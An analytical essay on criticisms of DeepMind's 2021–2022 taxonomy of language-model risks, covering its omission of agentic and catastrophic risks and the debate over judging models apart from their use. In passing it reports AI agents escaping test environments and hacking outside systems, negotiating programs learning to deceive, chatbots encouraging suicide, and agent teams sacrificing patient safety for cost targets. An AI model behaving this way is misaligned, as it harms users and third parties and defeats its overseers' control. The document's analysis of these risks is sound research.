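# Criticisms of Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy of language model risks, and its place between AI ethics and AI safety

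## What the taxonomy covers and what it leaves out

In December 2021 the AI company DeepMind published a taxonomy of 21 ethical and social risks from language models. A shorter version followed in June 2022 at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) used the taxonomy as the starting framework for a classification of AI risks in general. Critics have mostly objected to what the taxonomy omits and questioned whether anyone can study a model's harms apart from the people who make and use the model.

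A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, how probable each possible next word is given the words before it. It produces sentences, answers to questions or one side of a conversation by repeatedly picking a word according to those probabilities and adding it to the text.

### Authors, method and purpose

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021; "the 2021 report") runs to more than sixty pages. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022; "the 2022 paper") shortens it to sixteen. Both have the same 23 authors, all of whom worked at DeepMind and three of whom also had university affiliations. In *Language modelling at scale*, DeepMind announced the 2021 report on the same day as Gopher, its new language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers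 that training sets), so the authors were describing the dangers of something their employer was building.

Weidinger et al. began work on the taxonomy in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. According to their 2022 paper, DeepMind researchers first held "horizon-scanning" workshops, where they discussed harms already seen in language models and tried to foresee others. They then checked for gaps by reviewing literature from gender studies, philosophy, political science and safety research, along with policy papers and news reports. They drew on earlier work including "Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of ever-larger language models. As they describe the workshops, no outsiders took part. They had written in their 2021 report that responsible work also needs dialogue with affected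 communities and the wider public, but they left most of that for later.

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues wanted to help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions, to inform public discussion, and to guide research groups in reducing the risks. They tied the first of these aims to "broadening and structuring the discourse on AI safety and ethics". They restated the aims in the 2022 paper without naming either field.

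AI ethics and AI safety are research communities as well as subjects. AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI in use, while AI safety centres on robustness, misalignment (an AI system's pursuit of goals that conflict with those of its designers or users) and catastrophic risk (mass death or lasting loss of human control). Both took shape as fields from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophical work on human extinction and AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of science. The two communities also publish in different venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, count FAccT as one of the two main venues for AI ethics and find no peer-reviewed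 conference devoted to AI safety alone. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is also one of the taxonomy's 23 authors. The taxonomy drew on sources from both communities, but the group presented the shorter version at FAccT, whose audience comes largely from AI ethics.

### The six risk areas

The taxonomy groups risks mainly by how the harm comes about. The first area, called "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity" in 2021 and "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" in 2022, covers harm that arises because a model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training text. Weidinger et al. cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases.

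"Information Hazards" are harms from true statements. A model can memorise personal details that someone posted online and repeat them to a stranger. OpenAI's GPT-2 output phone numbers and email addresses in this way, without malicious prompting.

"Misinformation Harms" come from false or poor-quality statements. Weidinger et al. expect these even from powerful models, because models are trained to predict likely sentences, and a likely sentence can be false. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", though nothing in the text supports it. In medicine and law, a user who trusts a wrong dosage or a wrong account of the rules on owning a weapon may come to serious harm.

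In all three of these areas, harm can arise without anyone intending it. "Malicious Uses" covers people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. A fraudster could train a model on someone's old messages and have it exchange several messages with relatives in that person's style. At the time, most scams automated the first message but needed a human once the victim replied.

The "Human-Computer Interaction Harms" area applies only to conversational agents, which hold a dialogue with a user. People may think such a system has empathy or competence that it lacks, and so rely on it or confide in it. In one experiment cited in the paper, participants disclosed more private information to a "human-like" chatbot than to a "machine-like" one.

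The last area covers broader social harms, titled "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms" in 2021 and "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms" in 2022. For instance, customer-service staff might lose their jobs to a model, or keep them but spend the day checking its output. Weidinger and colleagues concede that such effects are hard to forecast because they also depend on employers, labour markets and the wider economy.

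### Observed and anticipated risks

The taxonomy labels each risk as observed or anticipated. Observed risks are those the authors judged to be already evidenced in language models. Anticipated risks had not yet been seen there but were, in the words of the 2022 paper, "considered sufficiently likely to merit attention". The 2022 paper sets out evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk and sketches the anticipated ones more briefly. The authors expected risks to move from anticipated to observed over time.

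The 2021 report lists 21 risks, 11 observed and 10 anticipated. The abstract of the 2022 version also gives the total as 21, but the paper's headings add up to 20, with 10 of each kind.

| Risk area | 2021 observed | 2021 anticipated | 2022 observed | 2022 anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion, toxicity | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
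| Malicious uses | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Weidinger et al. do not comment on the discrepancy, but comparing the headings accounts for it. They merged three information hazards into two and folded the risk that a model leads users into unethical or illegal acts into the broader risk of material harm from bad information. These changes removed two headings, but they added one by separating manipulation of users from the extraction of private information. The evidence for the manipulation risk included an experiment in which two programs, trained to negotiate with each other in ordinary language, learned to deceive without being designed to.

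Two risks changed label. Cheaper and more effective disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, and unequal access to the benefits of language models moved from observed to anticipated. In the first case, the authors seem to have revised their judgement of what counts as observed rather than found new evidence, since the three works on machine-written disinformation that they discuss as evidence in 2022 were all in the bibliography a year earlier.

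Weidinger et al. also sometimes use the label "observed" more loosely than they define it, applying it to risks seen in a related technology. They count as observed the risk that a conversational agent reinforces stereotypes by presenting itself as, say, a female assistant. Their main evidence concerns commercial voice assistants, and the 2021 report notes that most such products did not yet run on language models.

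### The stated exclusions

Both versions of the taxonomy cover only the risks of operating a language model. They exclude harms from making one, which the 2022 scope section calls "upstream", and point to other work on the working conditions of people who label training data, the supply chains behind the hardware, and the environmental cost of training. This exclusion is hard to apply to energy. The sixth risk area is supposed to cover the energy a model uses in operation, but the authors had few figures for this, so the 2022 paper gives estimates for training instead, of 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for GPT-3 and 380 for Gopher. They expected operation to use more energy than training eventually, since companies such as Amazon and Nvidia attributed 80 to 90% of machine-learning computing to running models.

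The exclusion of specific applications changed more between the 2021 report and the 2022 paper. The 2021 report excludes risks that "depend on specific applications", but a few lines later it includes applications such as conversational assistants, and it devotes a whole risk area to them. The 2022 paper resolves the conflict by limiting its scope to "raw LMs", meaning trained models considered apart from any specific product. This excludes chatbots for psychotherapy, for example. The one exception is for general conversational agents, which the paper covers in the area of human-computer interaction. A general chatbot that a lonely user treats as a therapist is therefore still in scope.

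The taxonomy also excludes models that combine language with other media, such as images, or with robotics. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that some of their findings would carry over to such models, but that these models "require distinct risk assessments". In 2022 they repeated the first point but dropped the call for separate assessment. In the long version, they also leave out the benefits of language models and do not judge whether the technology does more good than harm.

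Finally, the 2021 report excludes risks expected to depend on capabilities "several years in the future", for example those "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art". It separately excludes risks that depend on superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), in the sense of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The 2022 paper shortens both exclusions to a statement that it focuses on "risks appearing in current state of the art LMs", with a pointer to other work on superintelligence and on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). It adds that many of the risks on its list "intersect with longer-term concerns".

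Under the 2021 wording, whether a risk belongs depends on a forecast of how soon the necessary capability will arrive, whereas the 2022 wording refers only to present models. Read literally, the 2022 wording would exclude the ten anticipated risks, which by definition had not yet appeared in any language model, so it presumably means risks that models of the current kind could pose. A smaller revision also suggests a shift toward present models. In 2021 one heading under malicious uses covered help with code for "cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use", and the text mentioned autonomous weapon systems. The 2022 heading refers only to cyber security threats.

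Weidinger et al. made stronger claims about the taxonomy's coverage in 2022 than in their 2021 report. The report calls the taxonomy "initial" in its introduction and "merely a starting point" in its section on limitations. The 2022 paper calls it "comprehensive", a word DeepMind had already used in the 2021 announcement, although the authors still expected to add more risks.

For the longer-term risks, both versions of the taxonomy refer to *Alignment of Language Agents*, a March 2021 DeepMind paper by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues. Four of its six authors, including Weidinger, also co-wrote the taxonomy. The paper covers accidental misalignment, in which designers specify the wrong objective and the system learns to exploit loopholes in it or to deceive and manipulate people. Kenton and colleagues set aside several problems as complementary: malicious use, misplaced trust, job losses,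 worse performance for some groups of speakers and an unfair spread of benefits. Nearly all of these appear in the taxonomy a few months later. One group of colleagues seems to have divided the work, covering accidental misalignment in the first paper and most other harms in the second.

Kenton and colleagues used "language agent" to mean a system whose only possible action is to produce text, and Weidinger and colleagues adopted that definition. Agentic systems in the current sense instead pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools with little supervision. Weidinger and colleagues do not name such systems among their exclusions, and none of the taxonomy's headings is about them.

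## Does it neglect agentic and catastrophic risks?

People who say the taxonomy neglects the graver dangers of AI may mean that it covers only harms already under way, that it omits systems that act on goals of their own, or that it omits catastrophe. These criticisms need separate answers, because an agentic system can do minor damage and a person can cause a catastrophe with a system that has no goals. Critics seem to direct them at AI ethics as a field more often than at Weidinger et al., so they apply to the taxonomy mostly by implication. The main exception is the AI Risk Repository, for which Slattery and colleagues tried out the taxonomy on other people's lists of risks and recorded what did not fit, although their purpose was to build on it.

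### Harms already under way

Ten of the 20 headings in the 2022 paper are anticipated risks, so the charge that the taxonomy covers only present harms is wrong. Weidinger and colleagues were fairly cautious in anticipating these risks, and inferred many of them from related technologies, such as customer-service chatbots and industrial robots. By late 2026, there is enough evidence to check three of them.

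One such risk is help with cyberattacks. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues noted that people still had to correct code from language models, but expected later tools to write simple working programs with less and less correction. They feared cheaper malware, including malware that changes its features to escape detection. Language models can now clearly help with cyberattacks. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its new model's training. The model still scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

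How much harm has followed is less clear. In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), Clubic put the year's count of software vulnerabilities at more than 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Defenders search for flaws too, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share holds while the total doubles, roughly twice as many flaws would still be exploited.

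The 2021 report illustrates over-reliance with an invented exchange in which an anxious user asks a chatbot for therapy and the chatbot claims to be a qualified practitioner. Weidinger et al. acknowledged that there was little research on how people deal with powerful conversational systems. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The allegations go beyond over-reliance, but they describe much the kind of harm that Weidinger et al. had in mind.

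Weidinger and colleagues' forecast about jobs has held up best. They thought widespread unemployment was unlikely in the short to medium term, and worried more that new jobs would be badly paid and existing ones would become more monotonous, with customer service as their main example. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the data firm Revelio Labs put call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left moved to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But contact-centre and business-process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in November 2026.

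Weidinger et al. therefore did look ahead, mostly in the right direction, but they fell short by picturing the model as an assistant to a human programmer. In October 2026 eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said that Cathedral had overstated the risk. People had started those agents, but the agents did much more than help someone write code.

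### Systems that act on goals of their own

The criticism that the taxonomy neglects agentic systems is much stronger. In the overview table of their 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues name a mechanism for each of the six risk areas, and none of these mechanisms involves harm caused by a system pursuing an objective. They also list where risks originate, from the choice of training data to the cost of computation, but the list doesn't include badly specified goals.

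Some entries in the taxonomy do describe goal-directed behaviour. Weidinger and colleagues concluded from an experiment in which two negotiating programs learned to deceive that conversational agents might learn to nudge or deceive people if developers trained them in a more targeted way. They also describe how such a program can plan its next message by simulating possible continuations of the conversation. They list the deception under human-computer interaction and the planning under fraud. In both cases the victim is the other person in the conversation, and in the fraud case a human fraudster supplies the aim. Elsewhere they warn that users may yield "effective control" by trusting a chatbot blindly, but in that case users give up control without the system doing anything to take it.

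The state of the technology explains only part of this omission. The 2022 paper cites WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that searches the internet for sources, as a remedy for false statements. So a model that acted through a tool already existed, and the paper discusses how the tool could improve accuracy but not what else a model might do with one. WebGPT was far from an agent that works for hours unsupervised, so it is limited evidence, but it suggests that agentic risks were less distant than the paper's exclusion of distant capabilities implies.

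### Catastrophe

The taxonomy almost entirely omits two of the most discussed routes to an AI catastrophe, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and it does not rate risks by severity. Some of its categories are still broad enough to include very large harms. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that misinformation could undermine democratic decision-making, and their definition of malicious use sets no limit on the number of victims.

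The 2022 paper's examples of information hazards are private data, trade secrets, health diagnoses and, as a future possibility, military strategy. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons there or under malicious uses, although a model that explained how to make one would fit under either heading. The taxonomy could therefore include this risk without changing its structure, but it has no heading that would cover loss of control through misalignment.

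### What the AI Risk Repository had to add

The best evidence of a gap comes from the AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Slattery and colleagues sorted these risks by type of harm using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers pick the most suitable existing classification, try to sort their material into it, study what doesn't fit, revise the categories and repeat. The team started with the 2022 paper because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in their review and its categories were among the most comprehensive.

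One author then tried to place 100 risks in the taxonomy and discussed the results with a colleague. The risks that most often didn't fit involved AI system safety, failures and limitations, or attacks on weaknesses in AI systems. Slattery and colleagues added a seventh domain for the first group and expanded the privacy domain to include security weaknesses. They also added competitive pressure among developers and governance failures. They don't report how many risks failed to fit, so the size of the gap is unknown.

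In the final database, about 26% of the risks fall in the added domain, more than in any other, and 78% of the frameworks mention it. That is a large gap in a "comprehensive" list. The criticism carries less weight, however, because the database covers AI of every kind, including artificial general intelligence, which Weidinger et al. had left out. Also, 58 of the 74 frameworks date from 2023 or later, when their writers had more capable systems to consider.

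The added domain also covers more than agentic and catastrophic risks. Its six subdomains are misalignment, dangerous capabilities, lack of capability or robustness, lack of transparency, AI welfare, and risks from several AI systems interacting. A medical program that fails on unfamiliar patients belongs in this domain, though its failure is neither agentic nor catastrophic. The 2021 report discusses opaque models and describes undetected failures as a threat to AI safety, but it does so when discussing remedies and includes neither among its 21 risks.

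Slattery and colleagues also recorded how many of their seven domains and 24 subdomains each framework touches on. Three of the other frameworks are useful to compare with Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy: *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside; *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, which is about testing models for dangerous abilities; and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues. The last shares at least three authors with the taxonomy, including Gabriel.

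| Framework | Domains (of 7) | Subdomains (of 24) | Subdomains in the added domain (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | 7 | 16 | 3 |

The taxonomy covers well over the median framework's eight subdomains, and more than either of the two works on extreme risk. This does not show that it deals with danger more fully than they do, because a framework counts as covering a subdomain if the coders placed at least one of its risks there, however briefly it discusses that risk. By this measure, even the overview of catastrophic risks covers only one of the six subdomains in the added domain. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks.

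The coding can both overstate and understate the taxonomy's coverage. It counts the 2022 paper as covering a subdomain that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, though the paper's entry there is about code for cyber threats. Slattery and colleagues also assigned each risk only to its most relevant category, so the coding leaves out a remark, in an entry on manipulation, that an agent may deceive to reach an objective. The zero in the last column means that no listed risk fits best in the added domain, but Weidinger et al. may still have been aware of such risks.

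### Whether declaring an exclusion is enough

The obvious reply is that Weidinger et al. declared these exclusions and told readers where to look instead. For misalignment, they referred readers to *Alignment of Language Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues. The 2021 report also cites *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), on how to control an AI that only answers questions. It is reasonable to divide a subject between papers, and a list of language-model risks that also covered superintelligence might have been less useful to its intended readers.

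The referral to Kenton and colleagues is a good answer to the charge that the group ignored misalignment, but a poor one to the charge that it ignored agents. Their paper supplies much of what the taxonomy lacks on misalignment, though only for systems that do nothing except produce text. Neither paper covers models that run programs or use other people's computers.

Readers may also miss the exclusions. The title and abstract of the 2022 paper do not mention them, and the introduction says that no comprehensive taxonomy had been available for the "systematic and holistic evaluation" of language models. The limits are in a scope section on the second page, where anyone who reads the paper properly will see them.

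The 2021 report is more modest in its wording but easier to misread, because its guide for busy readers omits the section on limitations from both of its short routes. Weidinger and colleagues recommend the table of risks alone for a one-minute reading, and for a ten-minute reading they add the abstract, the bold text in the classification, and the directions for future research. They do send readers without a background in language models to the full introduction, which includes the limitations. A policy official who followed the ten-minute route could learn about 21 risks without learning that Weidinger and colleagues had set others aside.

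Weidinger et al. declared the exclusion openly, but that does not make their list safe to adopt as complete. Slattery and colleagues found the gap because they tested the categories on outside material before relying on them. An organisation that uses the headings as a checklist runs no such test, and nothing on the list would prompt it to ask what a model might do with access to tools. The word "comprehensive" makes this mistake more likely, and Weidinger et al. could have kept the more tentative language of the longer version instead.

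Later work has filled much of the gap. Chan, Salganik and colleagues presented *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* at FAccT in 2023, a year after the taxonomy appeared there. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases when designers leave open how a system should reach a goal, when the system affects the world without a human in between, when it acts as though it were pursuing an objective, and when it plans over long periods. They stress that calling a system agentic does not relieve its makers of responsibility. Gabriel and colleagues start from assistants that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, and they cover misalignment and dangerous capabilities. A 2023 successor by Weidinger and others also extends to all seven domains. These additions count in favour of Weidinger et al., who had said that the list would need updating, but the gap remains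 in the 2021 and 2022 versions.

### Agents that leave a test environment

The missing heading would cover incidents in which AI agents get out of test environments and hack other systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed such incidents, and in December 2026 Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies.

"Malicious uses" is the closest area by subject because it includes cyber threats. But Weidinger and colleagues define this area as harm from "humans intentionally using" a model to cause harm. Even if testers had set the agents a hacking exercise, they would have intended attacks only inside the test environment, so the area would fit only if someone had wanted the outside systems attacked.

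"Misinformation harms" requires no ill intent, but the harm has to pass through a person who believes something false or acts on poor information. An agent can break into a computer without misleading anybody. The other areas do not fit either. An intrusion might expose private data, which would be an information hazard, but that would classify only one result of the intrusion, not the intrusion itself.

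The Repository's added domain can cover the case, though not in one obvious place. Slattery and colleagues define misalignment broadly enough to include systems that exploit flaws in how developers reward them, and they list the ability to escape "operational confines" among dangerous capabilities. The escape alone does not establish its cause, because an agent that finds an unforeseen route to an assigned goal could look the same from outside as one with aims hostile to its makers. Going by the Reuters account, the escape was also not a catastrophe. A list of risks can therefore have a serious gap on agentic systems even if the worst fears about AI are far-fetched.

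Timing is another difficulty, because testing usually comes before release. When Slattery and colleagues coded both versions of the taxonomy by when each risk occurs, they found none specific to the period before deployment. But the events came about five years after Weidinger et al. finished their list, and they had excluded distant capabilities. That rule justified leaving out such a case in 2021, though it no longer does for someone using the list in 2026.

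The heading a risk falls under matters because the remedies depend on it. For malicious uses, Weidinger and colleagues recommend controlling who can access a model and monitoring how they use it. Restricting access to trusted users offers little protection when the users are the developer's own testers and the agent does something none of them asked for.

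## Can a model's harms be separated from how it is made and used?

Weidinger and colleagues separate the language model from how it is made and used by excluding upstream harms and most specific applications. Objections to the first exclusion apply to the taxonomy mainly by implication, since the best-known work on how language models are made came out before it. At least one group of critics names the taxonomy directly in objecting to the second.

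### How a model is made

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. They presented the paper at FAccT in March 2021, nine months before the taxonomy appeared. The comparison here is based on the two texts, not on any comment by Bender or Gebru about the taxonomy.

The other two authors were Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", whom Bender (2022) identified as Margaret Mitchell in slides titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. Gebru and Mitchell led a team on AI ethics at Google. In late 2020, managers there asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it, saying it ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for complying and left the company that December. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired.

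Bender and colleagues argue that environmental impact should be considered first, before anyone builds a model. They cite an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They are mainly concerned about who is harmed. People in the Maldives, which rising seas will probably cover by 2100, suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models, while nobody builds comparable ones for their language, Dhivehi.

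Weidinger et al. list unequal access to the benefits of language models as a risk, but refer readers to other work for the environmental harm of training. Their taxonomy therefore includes the benefits but omits much of the harm that Bender et al. wanted to weigh against them. This omission matters less for total emissions, since both groups thought that running models could come to use more energy than training them. It matters more for the decision to build a model, because training causes emissions even if nobody uses the result.

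Both groups trace bias largely to training text, but Bender and colleagues say more about where that text comes from. OpenAI gathered the data for GPT-2 by following links from the forum Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's US users were men. Another large collection left out every page containing any of about 400 banned words. The filter may have removed pornography, but it probably also removed pages written by and for LGBTQ people.

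Bender and colleagues say developers incur "documentation debt" when they collect more text than anyone can describe afterwards, and propose collecting only as much as the project has the resources to document. Weidinger and colleagues also recommend documentation, but they accept the size of the datasets and suggest partly automated curation to manage it. The two groups differ little on bias. Weidinger et al. include biased text in their scope because it causes harm when the model is used, even though the cause lies in training.

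The two papers differ more on whether models understand language. Bender and colleagues say that models do not, because they learn from the form of text and have no access to its meaning. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability, leaving the reader to supply the meaning. Weidinger and colleagues say only that a model with no link between words and the world may be unable to tell whether a statement is true. They use this point to explain false output. Bender and colleagues also use the lack of understanding to question the direction of research, suggesting that high test scores might be leading the field "down the garden path". Language models can now write and test working software, which counts against that worry. Fluent falsehoods can mislead readers whether or not the model understands them.

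The deepest disagreement is about how to address the harms. Bender and colleagues ask whether ever larger models are "inevitable or necessary", and they advocate moving away from building them. For teams that continue, they recommend a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. Weidinger and colleagues instead hold the organisations that build models responsible for assessing and reducing the risks. They accept that in some high-stakes fields nobody may be able to give strong enough assurances, and that this could rule out certain uses, but they do not apply the same reasoning to whether a model should be built.

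Weidinger et al. wanted the taxonomy to support responsible decisions by organisations, and the first of those decisions is whether to train a model at all. Excluding upstream harms weakens the taxonomy most for this decision. An organisation could still decide against training because of the harms on the list, but it would be considering only some of the harms involved.

### The argument from deployment context

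The objection to separating a model from its use is that harm always happens to someone in a particular setting, and the same output can do different harm in different settings. On this view, nobody can list the harms of a raw language model without considering its deployment context (the product, users, institution and purpose involved).

How much harm the same text does can depend on who reads it, for what purpose, and whether anyone checks it. Suppose a model writes that an adult can safely take ten times the true maximum dose of a drug. In a short story, the line might show that a doctor is incompetent, and few readers would act on it. In a clinic, a nurse who relied on it could poison a patient unless a pharmacist caught the mistake.

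The premises are sound, but the conclusion goes too far. A manufacturer can put a warning on a bottle of bleach without knowing where it will end up. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), by Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, also uses bleach as an example, and distinguishes hazards, harms and risks. A hazard is a possible source of an adverse outcome, a harm is the outcome itself, and a risk combines the likelihood that the hazard leads to harm with the impact of that harm. In these terms, one can list a raw model's hazards but cannot say how large the risks are without knowing the setting.

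Weidinger and colleagues do not rate their risks by severity, so most of the taxonomy still holds against this argument as a list of hazards, even though they call the entries risks. They also look beyond raw models. Their entry on medical misinformation describes a user who follows bad advice about a dose, so it already assumes a setting in which the model is used. Some of the entry's evidence comes from a test by medical practitioners, in which a chatbot built on GPT-3 endorsed suicide to a fictitious patient.

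Derczynski and colleagues criticise the taxonomy by name, calling it and a similar list "invaluable for mapping the harm landscape but too broad for individual risk assessments". They point out that false information may be a high risk when someone asks about politics and a low one in creative writing. An assessor who applies the same 21 headings to a product for each use will waste effort on one and may miss a risk in the other.

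Their alternative is a set of cards, one for each risk. Each card describes the risk, who may suffer what kind of harm, and the conditions under which the harm occurs, and includes a sample prompt and output. The card for hate speech, for example, lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the group under attack, and legal harm to the publisher, who is at risk only if they publish the text without disavowing it. To assess a product, an auditor first describes how people will use it, then selects the relevant cards and tests the model by hand against each one.

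Derczynski and colleagues object only to using a taxonomy as an assessment procedure, and they still file each card under the taxonomy's headings. When a general-purpose model has no specific use or audience, they let assessors work through the full set of cards, which restores much of the taxonomy's breadth. Their method is also somewhat less forward-looking. Their first set of cards leaves out risks that the literature mentioned without documenting any harm, whereas about half of the taxonomy's entries are anticipated risks.

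Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the general case against judging models alone in *AI safety is not a model property*, though they do not name the taxonomy. They write mainly about misuse. A phishing email, for instance, may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with the malicious content on the web page it links to. The model that writes the email has no access to that page, so developers can't make it refuse phishing emails without making it refuse all emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

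Their argument bears on the "Malicious Uses" area, which includes personalised scams. But Weidinger and colleagues had already made a similar point in 2022, writing that telling disinformation from entertainment may require knowing the user's intent. Their main remedies for malicious use, limiting access and monitoring, also work largely outside the model.

The essay lends less support to the drug-dose example, because Narayanan and Kapoor put overreliance on flawed medical advice outside their scope and say that studying models makes sense there. That seems right, since how often a model gets doses wrong is a fact about the model that every clinic would want to know, even though the harm depends on what the clinic does with the answers.

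### Reasons to examine the model by itself

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment. Protection against leaks of private data is a good example of the first kind, because if a model memorises a phone number from its training text, any product built on that model may reveal it.

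Developers can remove personal details from the data before training. They can also use differential privacy, a family of methods that limit what anyone can infer about one person from a dataset, although Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2022 that its suitability for training large models from scratch was still unproven. The damage from a leak also depends on who obtains the details, so Weidinger and colleagues recommended in their 2021 report restricting access and uses as well as improving training data. Bender and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are more prone to leaking such details, so the choice of model size before training can affect a harm that appears only in use.

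Weidinger and colleagues give two further reasons for starting with the model. First, some risks, especially those that come from training text, may be easier to reduce during early research than in a finished product, and an early correction can benefit many products. Second, in 2022 only a few research groups and application developers had access to raw models, so if they did not look for problems early, hardly anyone else could. The second reason is weaker now that some developers publish their models, but it still holds for models that companies keep private.

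These are reasons to study a model by itself as a first step, but Weidinger and colleagues never said that this was enough. In the discussion section of their 2022 paper, they wrote that researchers need to analyse the user and the model together to understand how people respond to human-like systems. For products in use, they recommended ethnography, in which researchers observe people in their own surroundings. They hoped such methods would prevent "compartmentalisation whereby some risks are overlooked". Critics make a similar complaint about the scope of the taxonomy itself.

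### Three layers of evaluation

A year later, six of the taxonomy's authors and seven other researchers at Google DeepMind turned that recommendation into a framework. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) borrows from safety engineering the idea that testing each component separately does not establish that a complex system is safe. It proposes three layers of evaluation, each covering more of the system's setting than the last.

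The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, such as its training data and outputs. A test at this layer might measure how often the system makes false statements. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, such as whether they believe the false statements. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. Researchers might study, for example, whether false statements have reduced trust in public information. They can work on all three layers at the same time.

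Weidinger and colleagues gave AI developers the main responsibility for the first layer, makers of applications for the second, and governments and other outside bodies for much of the third. When they surveyed existing evaluations in October 2023, they found that most tested capability and few dealt with the other two layers. The framework appears again in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in how people label data.

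Weidinger and colleagues now accept most of what the critics argued about use, saying that context determines whether a capability causes harm. In an example similar to the drug one, they note that factual errors may matter more in a news application than in a tool for creative writing. Yet they keep a general list of harms in six areas and apply every area at every layer. How researchers should evaluate a harm, and how much of it is acceptable, depends on context, but they can still include the harm in a general list. This is the stronger position, and it answers the argument from deployment context without giving up the taxonomy.

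Weidinger and colleagues concede less on how models are made. Their 2023 list does bring back upstream harms, including environmental damage from developing models and data workers' exposure to disturbing material. They also want evaluation to begin when a developer first plans a system and to influence whether training continues. This brings them closer to Bender et al., but they still do not ask whether the field needs larger models.

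### The same model, alone and in a team

A model's setting can also consist of other AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed how the work was organised, comparing single agents with teams of agents. Their experiment therefore tests one premise of the argument about use, though they do not cite the taxonomy.

Each team had one project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, no program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. In the other main task, they built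 a news recommender and had to balance a low rate of misinformation against a high number of views.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic Claude models. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety, measured as the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles free of misinformation.

| Claude model | Sepsis: team shortfall | News: team shortfall |
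|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

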